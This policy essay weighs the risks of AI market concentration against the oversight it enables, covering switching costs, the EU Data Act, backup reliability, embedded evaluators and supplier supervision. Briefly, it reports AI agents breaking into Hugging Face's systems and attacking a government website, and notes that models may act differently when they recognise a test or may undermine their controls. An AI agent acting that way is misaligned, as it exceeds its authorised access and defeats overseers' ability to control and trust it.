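Changes in market share also exaggerate switching when a market is growing. OpenRouter's daily usage rose from about 50 billion tokens to more than 250 billion between January and April 2025. A developer that began with half the market and kept every customer at the same level of use would have fallen to about 10%.

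OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, points out that the platform's shared interface keeps technical obstacles low. Many customers are also young software companies, and an insurer with a compliance department would probably switch more slowly. Even on OpenRouter, each kind of task had few main suppliers. Programming, health and marketing were each about as concentrated as a market split equally among two or three developers.

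Low prices alone have not persuaded most OpenRouter customers to use open models. In Demirer and colleagues' data, open models' share of use rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that the share stayed below 30%, which does not fit these figures. Closed models may be better in ways that tests miss, or customers may trust famous developers more.

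### The EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act gives cloud customers a legal right to move to another provider. Its switching rules have applied since September 2025 and cover non-EU providers that serve EU customers, according to Penningtons Law's *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts*. Until January 12, 2027, a provider may charge a departing customer no more than its own costs for the switch. After that date, it may not charge for the switch.

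The ban does not cover every cost of leaving. RPC's *The EU Data Act is live* explains that providers may still use fixed-term contracts and charge "proportionate" fees for ending them early, a term the Act does not define. Mondaq reports that some large software companies expect departing customers to pay for the rest of their term. Others have begun to bill a year in advance, so they already have the money if a customer leaves. Regulators and courts have not yet settled whether these practices are lawful.

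Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* points out that the law is unclear on whether a customer may end a fixed-term contract early or only move its data. For the bank with $4 million left to spend, the answer matters far more than a transfer fee of a few thousand dollars.

Proposed amendments in the Digital Omnibus package would weaken the switching rules for some older contracts. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* describes an exemption for custom-made services under contracts from before September 12, 2025. It would not apply to basic computing infrastructure, and exempt providers would still have to stop charging for switching. activeMind.legal describes a second exemption, for smaller providers with existing contracts. The Council and the European Parliament still disagreed on the amendments in June 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons'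 *Regulating Data* (2026).

The Act helps customers leave a cloud more than it helps them keep a backup on another. Despite the ban on charges, providers may still pass on the cost of transferring data to some customers who use two clouds at the same time. TechRound reports that Google has gone further than the law requires by dropping these charges for some services, while Microsoft charges customers only what the transfers cost it.

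The Act also can't make one model behave like another. It lets providers withhold their own intellectual property, which probably includes the weights of a fine-tuned closed model. A company that switches could take its documents and training examples, but would still have to pay for new training and testing.

Competition authorities are also concerned about lock-in to cloud providers. In July 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that transfer fees and technical differences discourage customers from switching providers. That November, the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should fall under its strictest rules for large digital companies.

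Meyers and Bourreau (2025) are less worried about AI in *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*. They argue that the hyperscalers have so far helped competition by giving AI developers chips, money and customers, and they treat lock-in as a possible future harm. Amazon, Microsoft and two national regulators supported their project, though the views are the authors' own. Their conclusion fits the variety of models on sale, but customers with many models to choose from can still find it hard to leave the cloud that hosts them.

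### What a backup is worth

Suppose two AI services are each unavailable 1% of the time, and a hospital can switch from one to the other immediately. If p is the chance that each one fails and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the chance that both are down at once is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

The first term is the chance if the failures are independent, and the second is the extra overlap from shared causes, such as the same cloud or network. With a correlation of 0.3, the result is

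0.01² + 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.31%,

compared with 0.01% for independent services.

| Arrangement | Time without AI in a year |
|---|---|
| One service | 3.7 days |
| Two services, correlation 0.3 | 1.1 days |
| Two independent services | 53 minutes |

If each day without AI costs the hospital $50,000, the correlated backup saves it about $126,000 a year on average, while an independent one would save about $181,000. A backup that costs $150,000 a year to maintain and test would therefore be worth buying only if its failures were close to independent. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and the true figure will differ between pairs of services.

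Choosing a backup on separate infrastructure can matter more than choosing a very reliable one. In this example, halving the backup's downtime while keeping the correlation at 0.3 reduces the joint failure rate from 0.31% to about 0.22%. Halving the correlation instead reduces it to 0.16%.

A backup also needs enough spare capacity. If a provider with 40% of the market fails and its customers divide equally between two others with 30% each, demand on each of the others rises by two thirds, and they may slow down or fail too. If ten equal providers share the market, the failure of one raises demand on each of the others by only 11%. Backups are therefore more dependable in a less concentrated market, as long as the providers don't all rent computing power from the same cloud company.

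A tested backup also helps if a developer withdraws a model without notice, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, unless the same order or dispute covers the backup too.

Portability can also save customers money without a switch, because it lowers the premium a provider can charge before they have a reason to leave. If a company cuts its cost of switching from $100,000 to $20,000 by having prompts that work on both models and a ready set of tests, the maximum premium falls by $80,000 over the life of the contract.

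Wrong answers don't trigger a switch, and a second model that checks the first will miss many of the same cases. Suppose each of the hospital's two models misjudges 10% of scans as healthy or diseased, and their errors have a correlation of 0.42, the average that one 2026 study found among AI judges from different companies. By the same formula, both models are wrong on

0.1² + 0.42 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 4.8% of scans.

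The second model would therefore repeat almost half of the first one's mistakes. Switching to it wouldn't reduce the total number of errors either. The hospital would correct its mistakes on 5.2% of scans, make new ones on another 5.2%, and still misjudge the same 4.8%.

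## What oversight do a few large providers make possible, and is it worth the added risk?

A regulator can watch five AI developers and a handful of cloud companies much more closely than fifty developers spread over hundreds of hosts. In 2026 this concentration helped produce a joint safety agreement and place outside evaluators inside two leading laboratories, but only after some of the same companies' agents had caused serious incidents. Whether the added oversight is worth more shared failures depends mostly on how well people use the time it provides and how badly someone might abuse the power it concentrates.

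### The case for having few providers

A government with 30 inspectors who understand leading models could assign six to each of five developers, but it could not assign even one to each of fifty. An inspector who stays at one company for months learns which records matter and whom to ask, while one who visits twice a year mostly sees presentations.

Having fewer developers also means there are fewer places from which to steal a dangerous model. Thieves who obtain a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it where no one else can shut it down. If each developer had a 2% chance a year of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft a year would be 10% with five developers and 64% with fifty. Thieves might concentrate on those five, but each would have to become about nine times as likely to lose its weights before the advantage disappeared.

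A developer that keeps its weights private can also correct a fault for every user at once, as OpenAI did when it rolled back an update that made GPT-4o flatter people. A small group of developers can more easily coordinate a slowdown. If each company had an independent 95% chance of keeping a promise to slow down, the chance that every company kept it would be 77% with five companies but only 8% with fifty.

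### What a cloud company can see

Cloud companies can provide a second source of oversight. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Lennart Heim and colleagues compare them to banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and stop illegal transfers. They propose four roles for cloud companies, some much easier to carry out than others.

| Role | What the company would do | What was feasible in 2024 |
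|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect developers' weights from thieves | Protection against opportunists, but not against well-funded experts |
| Record keeper | Record who rented which chips and for how long | Already routine |
| Verifier | Check customers' identities and what they report about large jobs | Probably feasible for identity, type of job and amount of compute, but not for code or data |
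| Enforcer | Refuse or cut off computing power | Easy for a whole account, but not for one particular model |

A cloud company can work out the maximum number of operations a customer could have performed from the bill alone, using the number of chips and the rental time. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100s, so a customer needs about 32,000 of them for 90 days. A customer with 1,000 chips can perform only about 3 × 10^24 operations in that time, so the company can rule out a 10^26 run without examining the customer's work.

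Power use and network traffic help show what a large customer is doing. If tens of thousands of chips run steadily for weeks and exchange data with one another but hardly any with the internet, they are probably training a model. Heim and colleagues cite an experiment in which software sorted AI jobs among ten model designs with 95% accuracy, but they warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high in practice. If 10 of 1,000 large jobs were unreported training runs and the software judged 95% of each kind correctly, it would catch nine or ten of them but also wrongly flag about 50 other jobs.

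A developer could try to hide a large run by dividing it among several clouds, but this is hard when there are few of them. To perform 10^27 operations without running more than 10^26 on any one cloud, it would need at least ten clouds, each with tens of thousands of suitable chips. In a market with forty large clouds, it could choose which ones to use. Even in a concentrated market, cloud companies would have to share customer information to notice the split, and that sharing could raise competition concerns.

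Without access to a customer's code or data, a cloud company can't tell whether the customer skipped a safety test, trained on dangerous biological data or produced a deceptive model. Its terms of service normally forbid such access. Some newer chips might let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but nobody had fully tested this for large training runs when the paper appeared.

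Cloud oversight is weakest when the developer owns the cloud. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so it would have to report its own violations. Heim and colleagues say that developers and clouds with close financial ties also have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. They suggest whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and limits on some partnerships. When the largest clouds develop the leading models or invest in their developers, regulators can therefore easily identify the companies involved but have few independent parties to check what those companies report.

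The paper also warns that regulation could shut out smaller companies and risks "intensifying power concentration among hyperscalers". But it predicts only a limited effect on competition, because the duties would apply only to clouds that can support very large AI jobs and to customers that run such jobs.

### Six signatures and a list of trusted users

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and to give a board committee responsibility for fixing problems. The one-page accord covers most of the leading American developers with only six companies, and fifty companies would probably have taken longer to agree.

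The accord is voluntary, and President Trump described it as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not establish a common auditor or testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. Six large competitors may well choose standards that suit large companies, and developers outside the group will have no part in writing them.

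The US government's reviews of advanced models are also voluntary. Officials finished the framework for these reviews by August 1, but as they were preparing to brief companies on it, the White House would not tell Semafor whether it planned to publish the framework. A small developer not invited to a briefing might have had to decide whether to take part without seeing the rules. Private briefings are convenient for a government that deals with a few companies, but they disadvantage everyone else.

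The EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models and fine those that refuse or mislead it. When only a few companies train the most powerful models, the Commission's staff have time to follow up on each reply.

Developers can also decide who gets a dangerous capability first. Anthropic limited its Mythos model, which is good at finding software vulnerabilities, to a small group of trusted partners such as technology companies and banks. Fortune (2026) reported that it added 150 organisations in June. Defenders could look for flaws in their own systems before attackers had the same tool. Restricting access would have been impossible if Anthropic had published the weights, and much less useful if ten competitors had already been selling equally capable models to anyone. But it also lets one company decide which banks and hospitals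 get early protection.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to that of employees. Outside testers had often seen only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough:

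- A model can do harm while a company is still using it internally.
- Much of the risk depends on how well the company monitors its models.
- A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

Anthropic has begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and METR will publish the results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all its safety evidence, because some of it would help attackers or reveal trade secrets. Evaluators can examine that evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

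OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, announcing assessments by four organisations. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and that Goodfire will analyse models during training.

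Critics say this falls short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo, its evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that they have less access than Altman pledged.

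The companies also have some control over what evaluators publish. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report, based on anonymous sources, that both companies wanted strict control over evaluators' publications as late as October 5. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it removes confidential information but does not seek approval of the full text, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Apollo also has the right to explain publicly the limits of its work, including what it was unable to examine.

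A concentrated industry makes it harder for evaluators to be independent. An evaluator that offends one of fifty developers can still work for the other forty-nine, but if only two companies offer this kind of access, it could lose half its opportunities by offending one. METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a danger its methods miss could go unnoticed at both. Its staff may also need AI models to search huge activity logs, and a model may overlook mistakes it would make itself.

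Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. A useful test is whether a company ever delays or changes a model because of an embedded evaluator's findings.

### The incidents came from the same companies

AI development was concentrated in a few companies, but they still failed to keep their agents under control. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. Other companies then admitted to similar problems, including an attack on an Australian government website. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that three of the six signatories had disclosed incidents involving their agents. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging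 that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

These incidents weaken the claim that concentration itself provides control. Regulators had known for years which few companies to watch, but the companies promised the new audits only after the break-in. The incidents don't show that large developers are less careful than small ones would be. The largest companies run the most capable agents in the greatest numbers, so they would have more incidents even if each agent were equally safe. They also attract more attention, and a similar incident at an obscure start-up might never become public.

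They also show the limits of relying on cloud companies for oversight. A cloud company can see that a developer is using thousands of chips for a permitted job, but it can't normally tell whether the agents on those chips are taking a test or attacking another company. Embedded evaluators are more likely to notice the difference because they can read the agents' logs.

### Chokepoints or resilience?

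The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments rely too much on controlling a few companies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they propose resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. Resilience is a system's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. In a later essay for the institute, they compare it with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands.

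Nonproliferation is brittle, they argue, because it depends on a single chokepoint. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, the control fails everywhere, and a society that relied on it will have few other defences. Even without such a discovery, open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones within months (four on average in early 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate). To hold dangerous capabilities back for longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, and perhaps license every release. Resilience helps against attacks from any source. For example, a hospital that repairs a software flaw is safe from anyone who would have exploited it, whether with a closed model, an open one or no AI at all.

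Kapoor and Narayanan point to automated tools that for years have found software flaws faster than any human. Anyone can download these tools, yet they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. They also argue that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons. That argument is more convincing for finished models, which anyone can copy, than for training new ones, which still takes huge numbers of chips from very few manufacturers.

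Supporters of nonproliferation reply that society can't recover from some harms. A hospital can restore its computers from a backup after a cyberattack, but nobody can undo the deaths from an engineered pandemic. Derek Thompson, the writer the later essay responds to, thinks AI is also unusual because its developers can't predict what dangerous abilities will emerge, and that this may justify keeping some products off the market.

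Resilience can also begin before any harm is done, however. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker who gets instructions from an AI model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and can track access to dangerous materials. But these defences have to be in place before attackers have the models, so even a few months' delay can save lives. Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this, writing that restricting access might help in the short run and that well-run tests before release could give defenders more time.

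The two approaches can therefore work together if defenders use the delay, but they may not. Many users still hadn't installed a six-month-old fix when the Slammer worm spread. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be especially exposed to AI-assisted attacks. These organisations are less likely than a large bank to be on a developer's list of trusted partners. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, which the US government does badly, whereas restricting a few companies may take only an order from the president.

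Such orders are themselves a risk. In 2026 one letter took Claude Fable 5 offline worldwide, and a judge found that one of the government's two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was unlawful retaliation. A government could not have put as much pressure on a market with fifty interchangeable suppliers.

### When concentration pays

Concentration is worth having if it reduces the expected harm from undetected misuse and loss of control by more than it increases the expected harm from shared failures and abuse of power. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Only oversight that would be impossible with more providers counts in favour of concentration.

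In symbols, it pays if

m × d × u + L > F + P.

Here m is the expected harm from misuse in each month that attackers have a new capability and defenders are not ready. The delay before attackers get the capability is d months, and u is the share of that time that defenders use well. If defenders begin to prepare only when the delay ends, u is zero and the delay only postpones the harm. L is the harm avoided by preventing losses of control, F is the added harm from shared failures, and P is the added harm from unchecked private or state power.

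Suppose one dangerous new capability appears each year. Until defenders are ready, there is a 0.1% chance each month of an attack that costs $1 trillion, so the expected monthly loss, m, is $1 billion. Concentration delays attackers by four months, and defenders use three quarters of that time, which saves $3 billion. Closer oversight also prevents a quarter of the $2 billion in losses expected each year from uncontrolled AI systems, saving another $0.5 billion.

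On the other side, a $5 billion outage, about the estimated cost of the CrowdStrike failure, happens every two years instead of every five, which adds $1.5 billion a year in expected losses. The annual chance that a company or government uses its control of AI to do $1 trillion of harm rises by 0.1 percentage points, which adds another $1 billion a year. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results, in billions of dollars a year.

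| Assumption | Harm avoided | Harm added | Does concentration pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 3.5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Oversight prevents no losses of control | 3.0 | 2.5 | Yes |
| The delay is two months instead of four | 2.0 | 2.5 | No |
| Defenders use a quarter of the delay | 1.5 | 2.5 | No |
| The chance of abuse of power rises by 0.3 points | 3.5 | 4.5 | No |

All these numbers are invented, but the calculation shows which assumptions deserve the most attention. With the other values unchanged, concentration is worthwhile only if defenders use at least half of the four-month delay. Likewise, the added chance of abuse of power must stay below 0.2 percentage points. A regulator could study how quickly hospitals repair their software and use past outages to estimate the cost of future ones. But nobody can reliably distinguish a 0.1% chance of a trillion-dollar abuse of power from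 a 0.3% chance, even though the difference reverses the answer.

Outages matter less when the possible catastrophes are larger. If the worst attack and the worst abuse of power would each cost $10 trillion, the $1.5 billion a year from outages hardly affects the result. Concentration is then worth the risk if it lowers the chance of such an attack by more than it raises the chance of such an abuse. A government or company that used AI to make its power permanent would also do irreversible harm, so the fact that some harms are irreversible doesn't settle the question.

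## Can rules keep the oversight without narrowing the market?

Governments can make compute rules easier on small companies without losing much oversight, but a market with more companies won't necessarily have fewer correlated failures. Duties that increase gradually, public computing power and open security standards mainly help more companies survive. Supervising critical suppliers and finding out which models institutions share do more to address correlated failures.

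### Duties that rise gradually

A developer with a 10% profit margin may avoid growing past $500 million in revenue if crossing that line costs it $10 million a year. A more gradual law would require 2 cents of safety work for each dollar of revenue above $500 million, reaching the same $10 million at $1 billion. The developer would keep 8 of the 10 cents it earns on each extra dollar, so growing would always increase its profit.

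Real laws can only approximate this with steps, such as a short report, then an outside review every two years, then an annual audit. The three tiers of the proposed FRONTIER Act are a coarse version of this approach.

Sharing audits cuts costs further. Suppose tests for dangerous biological knowledge cost $8 million to develop and $2 million to run on each company's models. Ten developers would spend $100 million if each developed its own tests, but $28 million if they shared one set. A levy on the largest developers could pay most of the smallest ones' share. The FedRAMP programme already shares cloud security assessments among US agencies.

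Both measures reduce the cost that rules add to building a model, but nobody has yet measured whether they change the number of AI developers. Both also weaken oversight in some places. A scale based on revenue alone would miss rich laboratories that sell nothing, so it should also count spending on compute. If every developer relies on the same tests, a danger those tests miss could go undetected at all of them. Regulators could share the expensive laboratory work but have a second evaluator keep some tests of its own.

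### Public computing power

Governments can also provide computing power to people who can't afford to buy it. The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) and Europe's supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, pool publicly funded capacity for wide use, according to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*. Europe's AI factories, built around EuroHPC machines, give start-ups and researchers computing time and technical help.

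These programmes have far less computing power than a leading developer. JUPITER, a German supercomputer linked to one of the AI factories, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation. A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy all of them for four months. The task force that planned NAIRR proposed a budget of $2.6 billion over six years. If the programme spent all of that on renting chips at $2 per chip-hour, it could run about 25,000 continuously. Google had the equivalent of about four million H100s at the end of 2025, 160 times as many as NAIRR could rent.

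In a year, 24,000 chips could complete about three runs of 10^26 operations, 30 of 10^25 or 300 of 10^24. Public compute on this scale can't keep a challenger at the frontier, but it could produce dozens of smaller models trained on unusual data. These would do more to prevent shared errors than another model trained on the public web. A health ministry could, for example, reserve chips for teams that train on hospital records. The BigScience collaboration set some precedent by training openly licensed language models on public supercomputers.

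Public compute does little to weaken oversight because the operator knows who is using the machines. However, private cloud companies administer NAIRR, so it may widen access without adding a new cloud provider. Corrigan describes proposals for a cloud that the US government would own and run itself, which would compete with private clouds as the Postal Service competes with FedEx and UPS. Supporters expect it to push down the hyperscalers' prices, but it would need far more than 25,000 chips to do so.

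### Competition policy for clouds

The other proposals in Corrigan's brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) focus on existing cloud providers. Cloud computing may be a natural monopoly, a market that one or a few companies can serve more cheaply than many. In that case, new entrants might fail or merge. Corrigan therefore emphasises making it easier for customers to switch providers, by requiring cloud services to work together and banning exit fees, as the EU has begun to do. He also points to the growth of Oracle and the AI cloud company CoreWeave as signs that new companies may be able to enter the market.

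Corrigan also proposes using antitrust law to separate the hyperscalers' clouds from their other businesses. This could improve oversight, because cloud companies would no longer have to report on their own models. But antitrust cases take years, as he acknowledges, and customers of a separated cloud would still go offline together if it failed.

Corrigan also wants the government to fund research into models that need less computing power and to require researchers to share the results. Cheaper training would let more developers enter the market, but it would also undermine compute governance. If a developer could match today's best model with a hundredth of the compute, the new model would fall below a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the developer's cloud bill would look ordinary.

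There is historical evidence that forced sharing can broaden innovation. A 1956 antitrust settlement made AT&T license its patents for free, and economists cited by Corrigan found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%. Unlike shared patents, however, a widely shared model can make its users fail together.

### Authorisation by published standard

Export rules could let any data-centre operator, whatever its size or nationality, import chips without a separate licence if it passes a published security test. An independent assessor would carry out the test, which might cover customer checks, access to the building, records of every chip and surprise inspections. A Malaysian cloud company could then earn the exemption that the November 2026 export rule gives its American neighbours, which should keep more hosts in the market.

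The precedents are incomplete. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule offered approval to foreign companies but set different limits depending on where they were headquartered. FedRAMP's recent reforms suggest that a government can speed up approval considerably.

A common test still costs small operators a larger share of their revenue. An operator that rents out 5,000 chips at $2 an hour takes in up to $88 million a year, so a test that costs about $1.5 million, as FedRAMP's does, would take less than 2% of that. An operator with 200 chips takes in up to $3.5 million and would spend about 43% of it on the test. Small orders would need an exemption or a simpler test.

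This design probably gives up the most oversight. An assessor can inspect locks and records, but can't tell whether a foreign government will later force the operator to let someone in. American regulators can also punish an American company more easily than a foreign one. A standard could make up for some of that lost leverage by requiring a large deposit, which the operator would lose if chips went missing.

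The standard should also specify results and not products, so that approved data centres don't all end up with the same security software.

### Supervising critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets financial regulators supervise the technology companies that banks and insurers depend on. It is meant to make failures at those companies rarer and less harmful without changing the number of suppliers.

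ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how the authorities choose which technology suppliers to supervise. They check financial firms' registers of technology contracts to find suppliers that many firms use. They then assess how much important services depend on each supplier and how hard the supplier would be to replace, and give it a chance to respond.

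In November 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities designated 19 companies as critical technology providers to the financial sector. The list in PwC Legal's *ESAs Publish First List Of Critical ICT Third-party Providers Under DORA* includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, but also the data company Bloomberg, the data-centre owner Equinix and the consultancy Accenture. The authorities can inspect these companies and demand plans for fixing problems. If a company persistently fails to comply, national regulators can order financial firms to stop using its services. Using that power could itself cause a shared failure if hundreds of banks had to leave the same cloud at once.

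The British version began in July 2026. According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, the Treasury designated the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties. Regulators can demand information from them and write binding rules, but only for services that matter to the whole financial sector. The law sets no limit on further designations.

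#### Are model developers covered?

Neither list includes a company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. DORA's joint oversight director expects AI companies to qualify but gave no timetable, according to Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. In Britain, City AM's *UK financial system exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks* reported that the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of 2026. HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024) allows about six months between a recommendation and a decision. Unless regulators have already privately recommended a model developer, designation is unlikely before mid-2027.

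Supervisors may already have some indirect oversight of some models. A bank that uses Google's Gemini through Google Cloud is buying from a designated company, so supervisors could ask how the service handles failures and updates. They would have less reason to examine how Google trained the model.

In July 2026 the European authorities also told financial firms how to manage the risks of frontier models. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* points out that this statement puts no new legal duties on developers. But banks pass DORA's demands on through contracts, which must cover matters such as audits, incident reports and moving data elsewhere. A small developer may have to negotiate these terms with forty banks, each using different wording. Direct supervision could replace some of that work, which may be one reason AI companies have told DORA's overseers they are interested in joining.

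#### Has supervision reduced failures?

It is too early to tell. Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents under DORA in 2025, and about 29% began with an outside supplier, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. These figures are mainly a baseline, because the authorities designated the 19 companies only in November 2025. In October 2026, a Google Cloud outage affected several European firms for hours, and a Microsoft outage the following month lasted 24 hours.

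A better measure would count how many firms each fault affects. The roughly 980 supplier incidents could be 980 separate faults or 20 faults that each hit 49 firms, and only the second would suggest serious correlated failure. Regulators could check this by grouping the reports by supplier and time.

### Mapping shared dependence

A list of contracts may not show which model a product uses. Suppose ten banks buy fraud detection from five vendors, two banks each. Each vendor has 20% of the market, but if four of them use the same model, one fault in it can affect eight of the ten banks. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index would be 0.20 for vendors and 0.68 for models.

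A regulator would map such dependence by asking every vendor to name its model, version and host, then combining the answers across the sector. Individual banks often can't do this. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% of surveyed firms relied on deep technical understanding of the AI systems they built themselves, but only 24% did so for outside systems. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a group that includes firms and regulators, report that vendors often change their systems at short notice. The group's members are working on ways to show which models, data and clouds a product depends on.

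The three largest model suppliers accounted for 54% of the relationships firms reported in 2026, compared with 44% in the Bank of England's 2024 survey. Some of the increase may come from changes in the questions and in who answered. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses and don't describe the whole sector.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 76% of financial companies used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. These add up to 168%, so many companies use models from more than one provider. Regulators would still need to know whether different companies use the same model for the same decisions.

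#### Testing for shared errors

A regulator can also look for shared errors without knowing any vendor's secrets. It could send every bank the same thousand invented loan applications, with answers that experts had agreed on in advance, and see which ones all the banks' systems got wrong. Very similar mistakes might reveal an undisclosed connection between two vendors' models.

The Bank of England plans a related experiment on whether AI agents in financial markets herd, or act the same way at the same time, according to Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*. The consortium's members warn that failures can coincide even where the underlying models differ, so tests of behaviour can detect problems that a list of models would miss.

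#### Limiting shared dependence

Once regulators know which models institutions share, they could limit how much of a critical activity depends on any one of them. Take the earlier example of 100 hospitals whose shared model fails on 1% of days, with harm that grows with the square of the number affected. If a rule moves half of them to a second model with the same failure rate p, and the two models' failures have correlation ρ, the expected harm is

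50² × [2p(1 − p)(1 + ρ) + 4p²].

| Arrangement | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| All hospitals use one model | 100 |
| Two models, correlation 0.42 | 71 |
| Two models, correlation 0.07 | 54 |
| Two models, correlation 0.07, but the second fails twice as often | 81 |

The two correlations come from a 2026 study of AI judges and may not apply to hospitals. The bottom row applies the same reasoning to unequal failure rates and shows that a very different model can be a worse choice than a similar one if it is less reliable. A simple cap on market share could therefore push hospitals towards a poor product. Regulators would do better to test pairs of models first and require a second model only where they find an accurate alternative that makes different mistakes.

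Mapping adds to oversight, but a complete map would also show an attacker which model to target. Regulators could publish only totals and keep the details secret. Limits cost more than mapping because each hospital group or regulator would have to test and monitor two models.

### More places to watch

Rules that keep small companies in business give regulators more companies to watch, but a regulator doesn't have to watch them all equally. If it has 30 inspectors and only five of 50 developers train models using more than 10^26 operations, it could assign five inspectors to each of those five developers and have the remaining five inspectors cover the rest. Each of the five developers would then have only one inspector fewer than if they were the only companies in the market.

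This works only while dangerous abilities require very large training runs. If twenty developers could build a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, all twenty would need close supervision, and no audit subsidy or security standard would fully solve that problem.

Much of the variety that would protect hospitals and banks can come from models below the frontier. A model that reads scans or checks loans may need far less compute than the most capable general model. Governments could encourage many suppliers for such work while closely watching the few companies that train the largest models.

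### Which designs act on correlated failure?

The designs below are ordered by how directly they address correlated failure. The order is a judgement based on how each would work, because no one has yet measured their effects on correlated failure.

| Design | What it changes | Effect on correlated failure | Cost to oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mapping, shared tests and limits | Reliance on the same models, and whether their failures coincide | Can find and reduce both shared errors and shared outages | Low for mapping, higher for limits |
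| 2. Supervision of critical suppliers | How often suppliers fail and how much harm follows | Mainly outages, until model developers join the lists | Low, though it takes skilled staff |
| 3. Public compute | The cost of building a model | Shared errors, if it pays for models trained on different data | Low |
| 4. Authorisation by standard | Privileges for some hosts | Shared outages, if customers spread across more hosts | Highest, because foreign operators are harder to verify and punish |
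| 5. Gradual duties and shared audits | The cost of complying with rules | Little, and shared audits can add a common blind spot | Moderate, because newcomers get less attention |

Mapping comes first even though it brings no new company into the market. Without it, a government that paid for ten new models could not tell whether they made different mistakes from the models hospitals and banks already use.
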